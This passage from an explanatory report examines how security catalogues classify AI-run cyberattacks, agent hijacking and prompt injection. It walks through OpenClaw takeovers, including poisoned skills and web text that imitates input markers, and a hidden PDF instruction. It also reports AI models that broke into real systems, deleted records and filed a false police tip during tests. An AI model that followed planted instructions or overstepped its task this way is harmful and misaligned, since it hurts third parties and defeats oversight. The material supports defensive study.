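Reports from real attacks mostly support the claim about actions. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) covers guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, all describing familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the industrial security company Dragos found that the models used in an attempted attack on a water utility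 produced no new techniques against industrial systems but greatly sped up the use of public ones. The attackers also wrote and refined a 17,000-line program for use after the break-in, in close to real time.

But the Dragos case also includes the behaviour that Anthropic wants to record. Claude recognised by itself that one system was close to the utility's operational network, judged it a potentially critical target, and looked for ways to reach it. ATT&CK had no number for that decision when Anthropic made its argument. So both sides can be right about this attack, and they disagree about whether the decision matters enough to defenders to deserve a label.

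A shared label for such behaviour would let researchers count the intrusions that an AI agent directed. At present they have to read every report, and the reports use different words. Companies could also compare cases, and security teams could design exercises that test their response to an agent-run attack. A label might also help when attackers can't be distinguished by their techniques. Trend Micro found two groups using agentic AI against governments and financial organisations in Latin America. Their tools and tactics overlapped so much that the main difference between them was that one worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. If agents tend to use the same public tools, a list of techniques will be less useful for identifying who is behind an attack.

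Detection is harder, because the evidence for orchestration is mostly in the AI provider's records. A long run of tool calls that respond to earlier results, with no human message in between, is fairly direct evidence that the model is making the decisions. GTG-1002 divided its attacks into small tasks, and a single task may look like routine security testing, so the provider also has to connect the tasks to each other.

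When the agent runs on the attacker's own machine, the victim can only infer that it orchestrated the attack. That would mean combining process, login, network and database records from many machines into one accurately timed sequence. Speed alone would not be enough, because forty logins in two minutes could come from a conventional script that tries one stolen password on forty computers. Stronger evidence would be an intruder opening an unfamiliar configuration file, finding a database named in it, and sending that database a sensible query nine seconds later. A script could not usually compose such a query, and a person could rarely do so that quickly. Even then, a company's own AI agent could leave the same trace while doing its job.

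A technique called "AI orchestration" would probably carry the same warning as MITRE's other AI entries, that the activity is largely invisible to most victims. The technique alone would also be a poor guide to an attack's severity, since Anthropic had concluded by September that autonomy and harm are separate.

The speed of these attacks matters to defenders whether or not the attacks are labelled. If an intruder needs a day to get from the first login to the stolen data, an analyst who opens the alert the next morning may still be in time. If an agent needs two hours, the same analyst is too late, even though the detection rule worked and the technique number was correct. Defenders need to respond faster, and perhaps to let software isolate a machine before anyone has looked at it.

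It might be better for MITRE to record the missing information in the campaign entry, by adding fields for who directed each stage and how long the attack took, and leave the techniques alone. That would give Anthropic something to count without requiring defenders to detect a new behaviour, and it would preserve MITRE's rule that a technique describes an action. This approach would depend on victims and AI providers publishing those details, which they often don't.

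Some of the orchestration is now also available as ready-made software. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks, which let agents carry out penetration tests. ATT&CK already has entries for software, including 842 in the Enterprise part of version 20, so MITRE can record such a framework like any other attack tool. Such entries do not help with attackers who build their own system, as GTG-1002 did.

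### What a revision costs

Version 19 of the catalogue split Defense Evasion, the tactic that covered avoiding detection, into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers damaging or switching off defences. The split made a lot of work for the catalogue's users. MITRE explained its reasons in a blog post in March 2026 and published guidance on the transition with the release in April.

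Five weeks after the release, Guru and colleagues published results that still used version 18. Their largest tactic was Defense Evasion, which appeared in 84.4% of accounts and no longer existed in the Enterprise part of the catalogue. Nobody can convert that figure from the published totals. Suppose that disguising files, which 64.7% of accounts did, now counts as Stealth, and that impairing defences, which 54.9% did, counts as Defense Impairment. Both groups fall within the 84.4%, so the overlap between them is at least:

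64.7% + 54.9% − 84.4% = 35.2%

More than a third of the accounts would therefore fall under both new tactics. The exact shares depend on which techniques each account used, so Anthropic would have to check its account records to calculate them.

The split also affected Impair Defenses (T1562), one of the most common techniques in the study. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* confirms that the new version reorganised it. According to Hermes Codex, an anonymous security blog, MITRE merged T1562 into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and teams that label tampering with security software as T1562.001 must switch to the new number. This is consistent with the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog, which lists tampering with security tools, the Windows event log, cloud logs and the Linux audit system among the added techniques. The new entry for the Windows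 event log cites a test whose title still contains the old number, T1562.002.

For a rule that raises an alert when somebody stops the antivirus service, the change looks like this:

| | Version 18 | Version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Somebody stops the antivirus service | The same |
| Tactic | Defense Evasion | Defense Impairment |
| Technique | T1562.001 | T1685 or one of its sub-techniques |

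Changing a rule's label doesn't change what the rule catches, but it can disrupt everything that relies on the label. Security teams often count their rules by tactic and technique to find gaps in their coverage. Suppose a team has 40 rules for impaired defences and relabels 25 of them. Its chart for the new tactic will show only 25 rules, and somebody may spend a week writing new ones for gaps that aren't there. An automated response triggered by alerts with the old number may also stop working once the alerts carry the new one.

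Anyone who creates or edits a custom rule in Elastic's software can choose only version 19 labels, so a team that hasn't yet remapped its existing rules must still use the new labels for new ones. Elastic explains how to find and remap the affected custom rules.

Part of the work is easy to automate because MITRE names a replacement for each entry it revokes and publishes each set of changes in machine-readable form. In the catalogue for industrial systems, for example, Default Credentials became a sub-technique of the new Insecure Credentials, and a program can make that substitution everywhere. A deprecated entry has no replacement, so someone has to decide what to do with each rule that used it. When MITRE splits a tactic, the right new tactic depends on the technique, so a simple substitution isn't enough.

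Reusing an old identifier can cause a less visible error. In ATT&CK, MITRE reused TA0005, the identifier for Defense Evasion, for Stealth. In July 2026, MITRE's data for ATLAS, its companion catalogue, still linked a tactic called Defense Evasion to TA0005. The link still works, but it now leads to a narrower category than the name suggests. MITRE's own catalogues became inconsistent within three months, so a company with years of old rules and reports will probably have the same problem in many places.

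Users of ATT&CK had this trouble well before AI-run attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense created *ATT&CK Sync*, a set of free tools for comparing versions, in response to "widespread difficulties" in keeping internal systems up to date with the catalogue. It later upgraded the tools with partners including Microsoft, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025), so even companies with large security departments seem to find the upkeep a burden. The upgrade came just after version 18, when MITRE replaced its old detection notes and retired a type of entry called data sources. Teams then had about six months before the tactic split.

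Unlike that split, a new category for orchestration would leave every existing label valid. But it would be hard to apply to old cases, because many incident reports do not record whether a person or a model chose each step, and often the victim never knew. MITRE could apply the category to GTG-1002 and a few other well-documented campaigns. The count for earlier years would still be close to zero whether or not such attacks had happened, and any later rise would partly reflect investigators starting to look for them.

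## Attacks that take over agents and the catalogues made for AI

GTG-1002 ran its own agents and had to break into its victims' networks, so ATT&CK had technique numbers for most of what it did. An attacker who hijacks an agent the victim already uses can skip much of that work, because the agent is inside the network, holds valid credentials and has its owner's permission to use its tools.

In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a hijacked email agent reads the inbox, as it does every day, and then sends an email, which its owner allows it to do. ATT&CK covers this behavior, with techniques for collecting email and for moving data out of a network. But it is hard to write a detection rule that distinguishes this email from the others the agent sends, because they all involve the same account, program and mail server. Logs of processes or network connections don't show whose instruction the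 agent followed.

Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, describes a form of data theft that can be even harder to spot. The attacker has the agent put stolen data into the parameters of a tool call that looks legitimate, such as an update to a customer record or a request to generate an image.

The latest versions of ATT&CK cover some of these attacks, including prompt injections hidden in invisible characters, but most of MITRE's work on hijacked agents is in ATLAS, the companion catalogue.

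### ATLAS and its agent techniques

ATLAS organizes attacks into tactics and techniques, as ATT&CK does. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the framework began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, and became ATLAS in 2021. Many of its older entries cover attacks on models themselves, such as poisoning their training data.

In September 2025 MITRE and Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. They include planting instructions in an agent's memory so that they affect later sessions, taking passwords and keys from an agent's configuration file, and stealing data through the agent's own tools, as in Zenity's example. In the same release MITRE renamed an older technique AI Agent Tool Invocation, which it now files under three tactics (execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement), so the label alone doesn't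 show what the attacker wanted from the tool call.

ATLAS has grown quickly since then:

| | September 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | about 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | about 70 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

The September 2025 figures come from MITRE's release notes, and the 16 tactics come from its July 2026 data file. The newer technique counts come from CyberDefenders and describe the May release. MITRE has added at least three sub-techniques since then. The newer counts of mitigations and case studies come from EC-Council, a training company that cites MITRE.

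The ATLAS data file lists a tactic for lateral movement, AML.TA0015, which MITRE created on 27 October 2025. Some commentators say ATLAS has no such tactic, which was true of the September 2025 release. In describing the tactic, MITRE mentions that agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

The data file also helps show where the two catalogues overlap, because it usually gives the ATT&CK number when an ATLAS technique has a counterpart there. For example, Escape to Host, which means breaking out of an isolated environment onto the computer that runs it, is listed with T1611. The entries for poisoning an agent's tools or collecting credentials through them have no ATT&CK number. But a missing number doesn't prove that ATT&CK has nothing relevant. The entry for destroying data through an agent's tools has none either, although ATT&CK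 has long had a technique called Data Destruction.

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly rather than irregularly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). New attacks should therefore reach ATLAS sooner than they reach ATT&CK, though users will have to check their labels more often.

### How strong the evidence for a technique is

Since September 2025 each technique in ATLAS has had a maturity value. MITRE uses three:

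- **Feasible**: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in another demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized**: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The field is necessary because ATLAS includes techniques that no attacker is known to have used, whereas ATT&CK mostly adds techniques only after they are reported in real intrusions. Defenders therefore get earlier warning from ATLAS, but the number of techniques in it is a poor measure of what attackers are doing now. In July 2026 MITRE still rated one of the agent techniques, poisoning a data source that an agent's tool reads, as only feasible.

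The ratings can change quickly. MITRE rated data destruction through an agent's tools as "demonstrated" in February 2026 and as "realized" by July. A single real incident is enough for the top rating, so a technique rated "realized" may still be rare.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own devices and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Users can extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions that often include scripts. In early 2026 security researchers found several ways to take it over. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases and published its findings on 9 February, six days after the last case.

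| Date in 2026 | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control interfaces that owners had left open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control of the agent's container |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill on a public registry | Any code the attacker chose could run on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | Commands ran on the user's computer, outside the sandbox |
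| 3 February | Instructions hidden in a web page | The attacker could keep sending the agent new commands |

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of open control interfaces for the agent ClawdBot. The researcher could read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for the services it was connected to. The researcher then used prompts in the chat interface to make the agent run its skills, and gained root access (full administrative control) inside the container that isolated the agent from the rest of the machine. MITRE matched each step to an ATLAS technique. PromptRiskDB's copy of the MITRE record, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, lists ten steps and ten techniques.

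The attack of 1 February needed one click and took milliseconds. The malicious page sent a request to the gateway, the program on the user's machine that controls OpenClaw, and changed the agent's settings. An attacker could use this to turn off user confirmation and move the agent out of its sandbox, so that shell commands ran directly on the computer.

In the attack of 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer used text on a web page that imitated the special markers separating the parts of a model's input. The model therefore treated the text as something other than web content and silently called a tool that could run anything. The script it ran added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a session.

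MITRE combined the four cases into one graph of attack paths and looked for recurring techniques. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation, and modification of the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". MITRE concentrated on the most frequent techniques so that defenders can deal with the likeliest weaknesses first.

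That goes further than the evidence. A chokepoint is a step that every path must pass through, so blocking it stops them all. A technique can be common without being a chokepoint. Judging by MITRE's summaries, the attack of 1 February did not need prompt injection. In the first case, stopping prompt injection might have prevented the takeover of the container, but the researcher could already read the credentials. Running commands through the agent comes closest to a chokepoint, because all four cases ended with the attacker able to run commands or code.

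"Adversaries" is also too strong, because researchers carried out all four attacks. Researchers may prefer methods that make a striking demonstration, while a criminal will use whatever works. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about real attackers in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 agent skills from two public registries in January 2026 and scanned them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials, then reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

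The malicious skills tended to follow one of two strategies. Some used ordinary code to steal credentials, often by downloading another program, while others put instructions in the skill's documentation to manipulate the agent. The two strategies were negatively correlated, so blocking prompt injection would not stop many of the skills that steal credentials. A single attacker produced 54% of the malicious skills, so the proportions could change a lot once that attacker stops or changes method.

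For prompt injection, MITRE recommended guardrails and restrictions on the tools an agent may call after reading untrusted data. But its list of defences against modification of the agent's configuration, one of the supposed chokepoints, said only "Still Under Investigation". A developer could put the settings file where the agent's own tools can't write to it, but that wouldn't have stopped the attack of 1 February, which changed the settings through the gateway.

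### One poisoned skill in three catalogues

In the 26 January case, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and published it on ClawdHub, OpenClaw's registry. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. When the agent followed the hidden prompt, the attacker's code could run on the user's system and steal credentials or other data.

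The ATLAS label for the ClawdHub skill depends on which version an analyst uses. In February the nearest entry was a compromise of the AI supply chain through software. MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning in March and divided it in July. One sub-technique covers malicious text that the model reads in a tool's description or instructions, and the other covers malicious code that runs without needing to influence the model. The skill belongs under the first. ATLAS labels the next step, in which the agent runs the attacker's commands, AI Agent Tool Invocation.

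OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Liu and colleagues name agent goal hijacking and supply chain compromise among the list's top risks. The poisoned skill is an example of both.

The closest ATT&CK entries are Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) for the skill and Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) for the commands. Neither covers the agent obeying the hidden prompt. Liu and colleagues had a similar difficulty sorting their malicious skills into phases adapted from ATT&CK. They put instructions that override the user's under Impact, the tactic for damage. ATLAS lists prompt injection under Execution, which fits better because the hijacking comes before the damage.

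The three sets of labels are useful to different people:

| Catalogue | A developer learns | An analyst learns | A manager learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | The skill's text needs checking as well as its code | To compare the agent's tool calls with what the user asked for | Whether anyone has used the technique in a real attack |
| OWASP | Which weaknesses to design against before release | Very little, since a risk is not an event to search for | Which broad risks to fund or raise with a supplier |
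| ATT&CK | Little about why the agent obeyed | Which process and account records to examine | Where the case fits in the company's existing reports |

For this incident, ATLAS is the most informative catalogue for whoever has to fix the agent. An analyst would still want the ATT&CK labels, because most existing rules and procedures for responding to an intrusion use them. OpenClaw's developers chose ATLAS, and the project's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that its community maintains, applies the catalogue to the agent, its gateway, its connections to chat apps and its skill registry.

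### Expel's rules for choosing a label

Analysts can easily disagree about which label to use when a catalogue has many overlapping entries. Expel, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks, adds ATLAS labels to its AI-related detections alongside the ATT&CK labels it already used. *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* (Crone, 2026) describes Expel's two rules for choosing ATLAS labels. Each detection gets one primary technique, and the label must describe the observed behaviour rather than the intent an analyst suspects.

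In Crone's example, an employee uploads a PDF from an outside supplier to a Claude workspace whose tools can reach internal systems. The document contains an instruction in tiny white text to search for credentials and summarise the results, and the assistant follows it. Expel's detection flags text that looks like an instruction but that the user never typed, followed by a tool call unrelated to the user's request. Expel labels the alert as indirect prompt injection, with tool misuse as the follow-on technique.

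Suppose Expel could see only the usage log, which shows an upload and then a search across several internal systems. One analyst labels it prompt injection because they remember similar cases, while another labels it credential theft because they think the employee is hunting for passwords. Both labels depend on a guess about who was at fault. Under Expel's second rule, both analysts should record the tool call shown in the log and put their suspicions in the notes. If they later obtain the text of the PDF, they will have the evidence to add prompt injection.

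Some classifications remain open under these rules. In Crone's version of the alert, the search for credentials is observed behaviour, and ATLAS has a technique for collecting credentials through an agent's tools, so an analyst could reasonably choose that technique for the second step instead of tool misuse. Crone also gives the alert two techniques without saying which is primary, though prompt injection seems the natural choice because it came first. MITRE describes its techniques as things that "adversaries" do, so even a careful description of behaviour can imply an attacker when the cause was an employee looking for a lost password or an agent that overstepped on its own.

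Labels that depend on what a detector can observe also make companies harder to compare. A company that records only usage will report fewer prompt injections than one that records the content of prompts and documents, even if both suffer the same number. But labels based on suspicion would be worse, because they would also vary with each analyst's experience and mood.

Expel's detections cover 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. Crone says the other three (Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging) happen on the attacker's side, where no monitoring company can see them. This is mostly right, but one technique that MITRE lists under AI Attack Staging is partly visible. In this technique, attackers have a language model generate malicious commands during an attack. MITRE notes that they may use a model in the victim's own environment, in which case the victim could have a record of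 the prompts.

### Whether academic schemes sort attacks more cleanly

Some of the disagreement between analysts comes from the catalogues themselves. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue that ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy each classify attacks by a different criterion and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Other schemes classify attacks by how the malicious text reached the model, what the attacker wanted, or how the attacker produced the text.

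The OpenClaw investigation shows that a single catalogue can also mix delivery routes with attack methods. MITRE's mapping gives the same explanation for three techniques: web search results, messages and third-party skills inject instructions that the agent executes. Drive-by Compromise and a technique for prompts that arrive through public-facing applications describe delivery routes, while prompt injection describes a method. A hidden instruction on a web page can therefore be both a drive-by compromise and a prompt injection, and a team that allows only one label will lose either the route or the method.

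Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by one thing only, which is how the attacker wrote the text to make the model obey. Their six classes correspond to six things an attacker can manipulate:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily an inspection can read it
- the reason given for complying
- the situation or role that the model is supposed to be in
- the form of the response

HiddenLayer's web page clearly belongs in the second class, because it imitated the markers of a more trusted source. That detail is useful to people who train or protect the model, but the ATLAS label, indirect prompt injection, doesn't include it.

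The scheme largely avoids mixing because Damianakis and Psounis record the delivery route separately and leave the attacker's goal and the search method out of the classification. To check whether the classes match real differences in wording, they used a language model to convert each attack text into a list of numbers representing how it was written, then grouped similar texts without using labels. The groups agreed with the classes about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so the classes reflect real differences in wording, but the boundaries between them are unclear.

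Damianakis and Psounis classify tricks that hide text from people without changing what the model receives, such as white text in a PDF, as delivery. They count encoding the same sentence to get it past a filter as part of how the attack is written, because the model then receives different text. This test is consistent, but it separates two tricks that serve much the same purpose. Attacks also usually combine several techniques, so an analyst who has to pick one primary label would still have to choose among them.

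Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) try to cover attacks on agents more broadly in *Agents of Chaos*. They reviewed 98 sources, identified 284 distinct attacks and put each into one of eight classes according to its "decisive causal mechanism". The class names suggest that they applied this criterion loosely. One class is named for a target (memory and stored documents), another for kinds of system (computer-use and coding agents), and a third for delivery routes (skills and supply chains).

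Truong-Le and colleagues' scheme still mixes the method of an attack with its delivery route. They treat malicious instructions in web pages, emails and documents as a single mechanism because all of them exploit the model's confusion of instructions with data. The hidden prompt in the ClawdHub skill exploited the same confusion, but their rules assign an attack to the supply-chain class when a skill is essential to it. The same prompt would therefore change class if the attacker moved it from a web page to a skill.

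A classification should record the delivery route somewhere, because defenders can often close a route more easily than they can fix a model. A company can quickly block skills from unknown publishers, but nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably ignore planted text. Truong-Le and colleagues record the delivery channel, the attacker's objective and the impact in separate fields, which may be more useful than the eight classes. A security team could add similar fields to its ATLAS labels. The supplier's PDF would then have "indirect prompt injection" as its method, "uploaded document" as its route and "credentials" as what the instruction asked for, and two analysts who disagreed about one field could still agree on the others.

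## Agents that overstep without an attacker

An analyst cannot record an attacker's method, route and objective when an incident has no attacker. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Nobody had ordered an attack on those organisations or hijacked the models. OpenAI disclosed one such case on 21 July. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that reported others over the summer.

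### Four break-ins during security tests

A September 2026 report by Anthropic covers four incidents. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, a common security test in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must retrieve a secret from a target machine. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left the connection open. The testers also didn't specify in any of the prompts which systems were in bounds. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

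| Model | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and used credentials from a machine that installed it to enter a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into third parties' accounts, then stopped once it realised they were real |
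| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Fifteen outside machines installed the Mythos 5 package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic took much longer to discover its incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. A week later, it published accounts of three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

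Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as severe. The four incidents spanned seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. At that rate, even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 153,000 hours, so human reviewers could not have done the second stage.

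### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake. In September it withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

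The September explanation was misalignment, meaning the models did not behave as their developer intended. Anthropic identified two forms: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Some of the evidence for bias comes from a test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified tool outputs from the incident as coming from a real or a simulated system. Each copy saw one output, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real, whereas the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

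That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, whereas the original model had only volunteered remarks while working. The copies also hadn't read the testers' assurance that there was no internet access, which gave the original model good reason to expect a simulation.

In another experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. The model abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

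Opus 4.7 instead identified the company as real, but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the right name and the model could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model stopped by itself, but it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in bounds also helped, but the effect weakened within a few turns. In the reruns, the model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Stating the scope in the original prompt might have worked better, since the model would have read it before choosing a plan. But over a 30-hour run, relying on an instruction alone seems unwise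 when a permission rule could block the action.

### A false tip to the police

An agent can overstep without breaking into a system. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that month that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

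A false tip is harder to detect from technical traces than a break-in. Submitting a form on a public website requires no stolen password or malicious code, and a log of the network traffic would show an ordinary visit. A reviewer would have to read what the agent wrote and know that it was untrue.

### What each label leads people to fix

Security staff and journalists have described these events in several ways. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, called OpenAI's case more of a containment story than an attacker story. TechSpot quoted Anthropic on a "failure of operational security", while Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, put the agents themselves in the headline. The wording affects what people do next:

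| Label | Implied cause | Likely response | What it leaves out in the Mythos 5 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person with bad intentions | Ban the account and perhaps call the police | Nobody asked for an attack on a real organisation |
| Accident | Bad luck or an honest error | Repair the damage and tell those affected | The model had considerable evidence that the internet was real |
| Misconfiguration | Whoever set up the environment | Close the connection and check other environments | The model carried on despite that evidence |
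| Misaligned behaviour | The model and its training | Retrain the model, test it again and restrict its use | The environment should have had no connection |

"Misuse" is the least fitting term for an agent's own overstepping. The word can be stretched to cover it, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists misuse separately from malfunction and unintended actions. A responder who reads "misuse" in a report will probably start looking for a malicious user, and in this case there was none.

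The case for treating the four incidents as misconfiguration is stronger. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, and isolating an environment is much easier than changing how a model behaves. But a missing barrier cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

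The word "accident" best fits the case of Opus 4.7, whose real target had the same name as the fictional one. Even in that case, the model almost never questioned whether it had permission. A human tester who found that the target was a real company would be expected to ask before deleting its records.

An incident can involve both misconfiguration and misalignment, and its record should have room for both. Anthropic's response addressed both. It hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners, and it also added tests for the behaviour and expanded its alignment training. Anthropic would have had much less reason to add those tests and expand that training under the July explanation.

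When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were still willing to do so about 30% of the time. The recreation was a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

### Techniques without an adversary

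ATT&CK has entries for much of what the models did. Publishing the malicious package fits Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), and deleting a company's records fits Data Destruction. These labels help the victims, who, regardless of who was responsible, need to remove the package, replace leaked credentials and restore the records. Expel's rule of labelling observed behaviour instead of suspected intent would lead to the same labels.

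ATT&CK's tactics fit less well, because a tactic is an adversary's goal and Mythos 5's goal was to finish an exercise. ATT&CK lists Data Destruction under the Impact tactic, which suggests that somebody wanted to hurt the company. An analyst who assumes this might spend days waiting for a ransom demand or trying to match the incident to a known threat group.

The false tip is hard to label even at the level of techniques. The Generate Content technique covers material made to deceive people, but it describes a step in preparing an attack, and there was no attack here. Using that label would give the police no useful information and would wrongly count the tip as an AI-assisted attack.

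Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the US agency CISA has also added ATT&CK technique detail to its incident reports. If a victim of the Mythos 5 package reported the correct technique, that entry would look the same as one for a criminal's package. The report would have to state separately that the package came from an AI company's test, which the victim may not know.

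### How US agencies define a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes a category for such cases, the SI control incident. SI stands for "super intelligence", now the US government's preferred term for AI. An SI control incident is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

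"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, or if somebody has planted a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. This is close to Cisco's distinction between hijacking and overstepping. Under either scheme, an attack can be misclassified as the agent's own overstepping if nobody finds the planted text.

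The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission may cause only a control incident.

The Philadelphia tip fits this definition better than it fits ATT&CK, because unauthorised communication with an outside party is one of the agencies' examples. It is less clear whether the tip was "significant", since a company could reasonably call one spam message trivial, but the police could reasonably object to false information about a murder.

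The break-ins raise a question about what counts as an instruction. The testers told the models to attack something but did not say what was out of bounds, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the name it was given. The incident still seems to meet the definition, which includes implicit limits, because the testers had described a fictional target and a closed environment. If an operator gave vaguer instructions, it would be much harder to tell whether an agent had overstepped.

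The agencies also define near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An agent that found an open internet connection and did not use it would probably qualify. Such cases are worth counting because the open connection poses the same risk when the next model runs there.

### The ten practices

The guidance is voluntary. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say that it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Its ten practices follow the usual stages of handling an incident:

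| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
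| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Several of the technical controls address what went wrong in Anthropic's tests. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents clear instructions about the scope of a task, restricting network access to an approved list where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. An approved list would have stopped the models from reaching PyPI. The gateway would also have produced a record, separate from the model's transcript, that someone could have checked that day.

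To detect problems, organisations should decide in advance which signs indicate a control incident or near-miss and how to score its severity. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now each company has to devise its own. Two companies could therefore score the same event very differently, which matters because some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents.

Johnson reports that the agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This advice is hard to follow at the scale of Anthropic's search. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was so much data.

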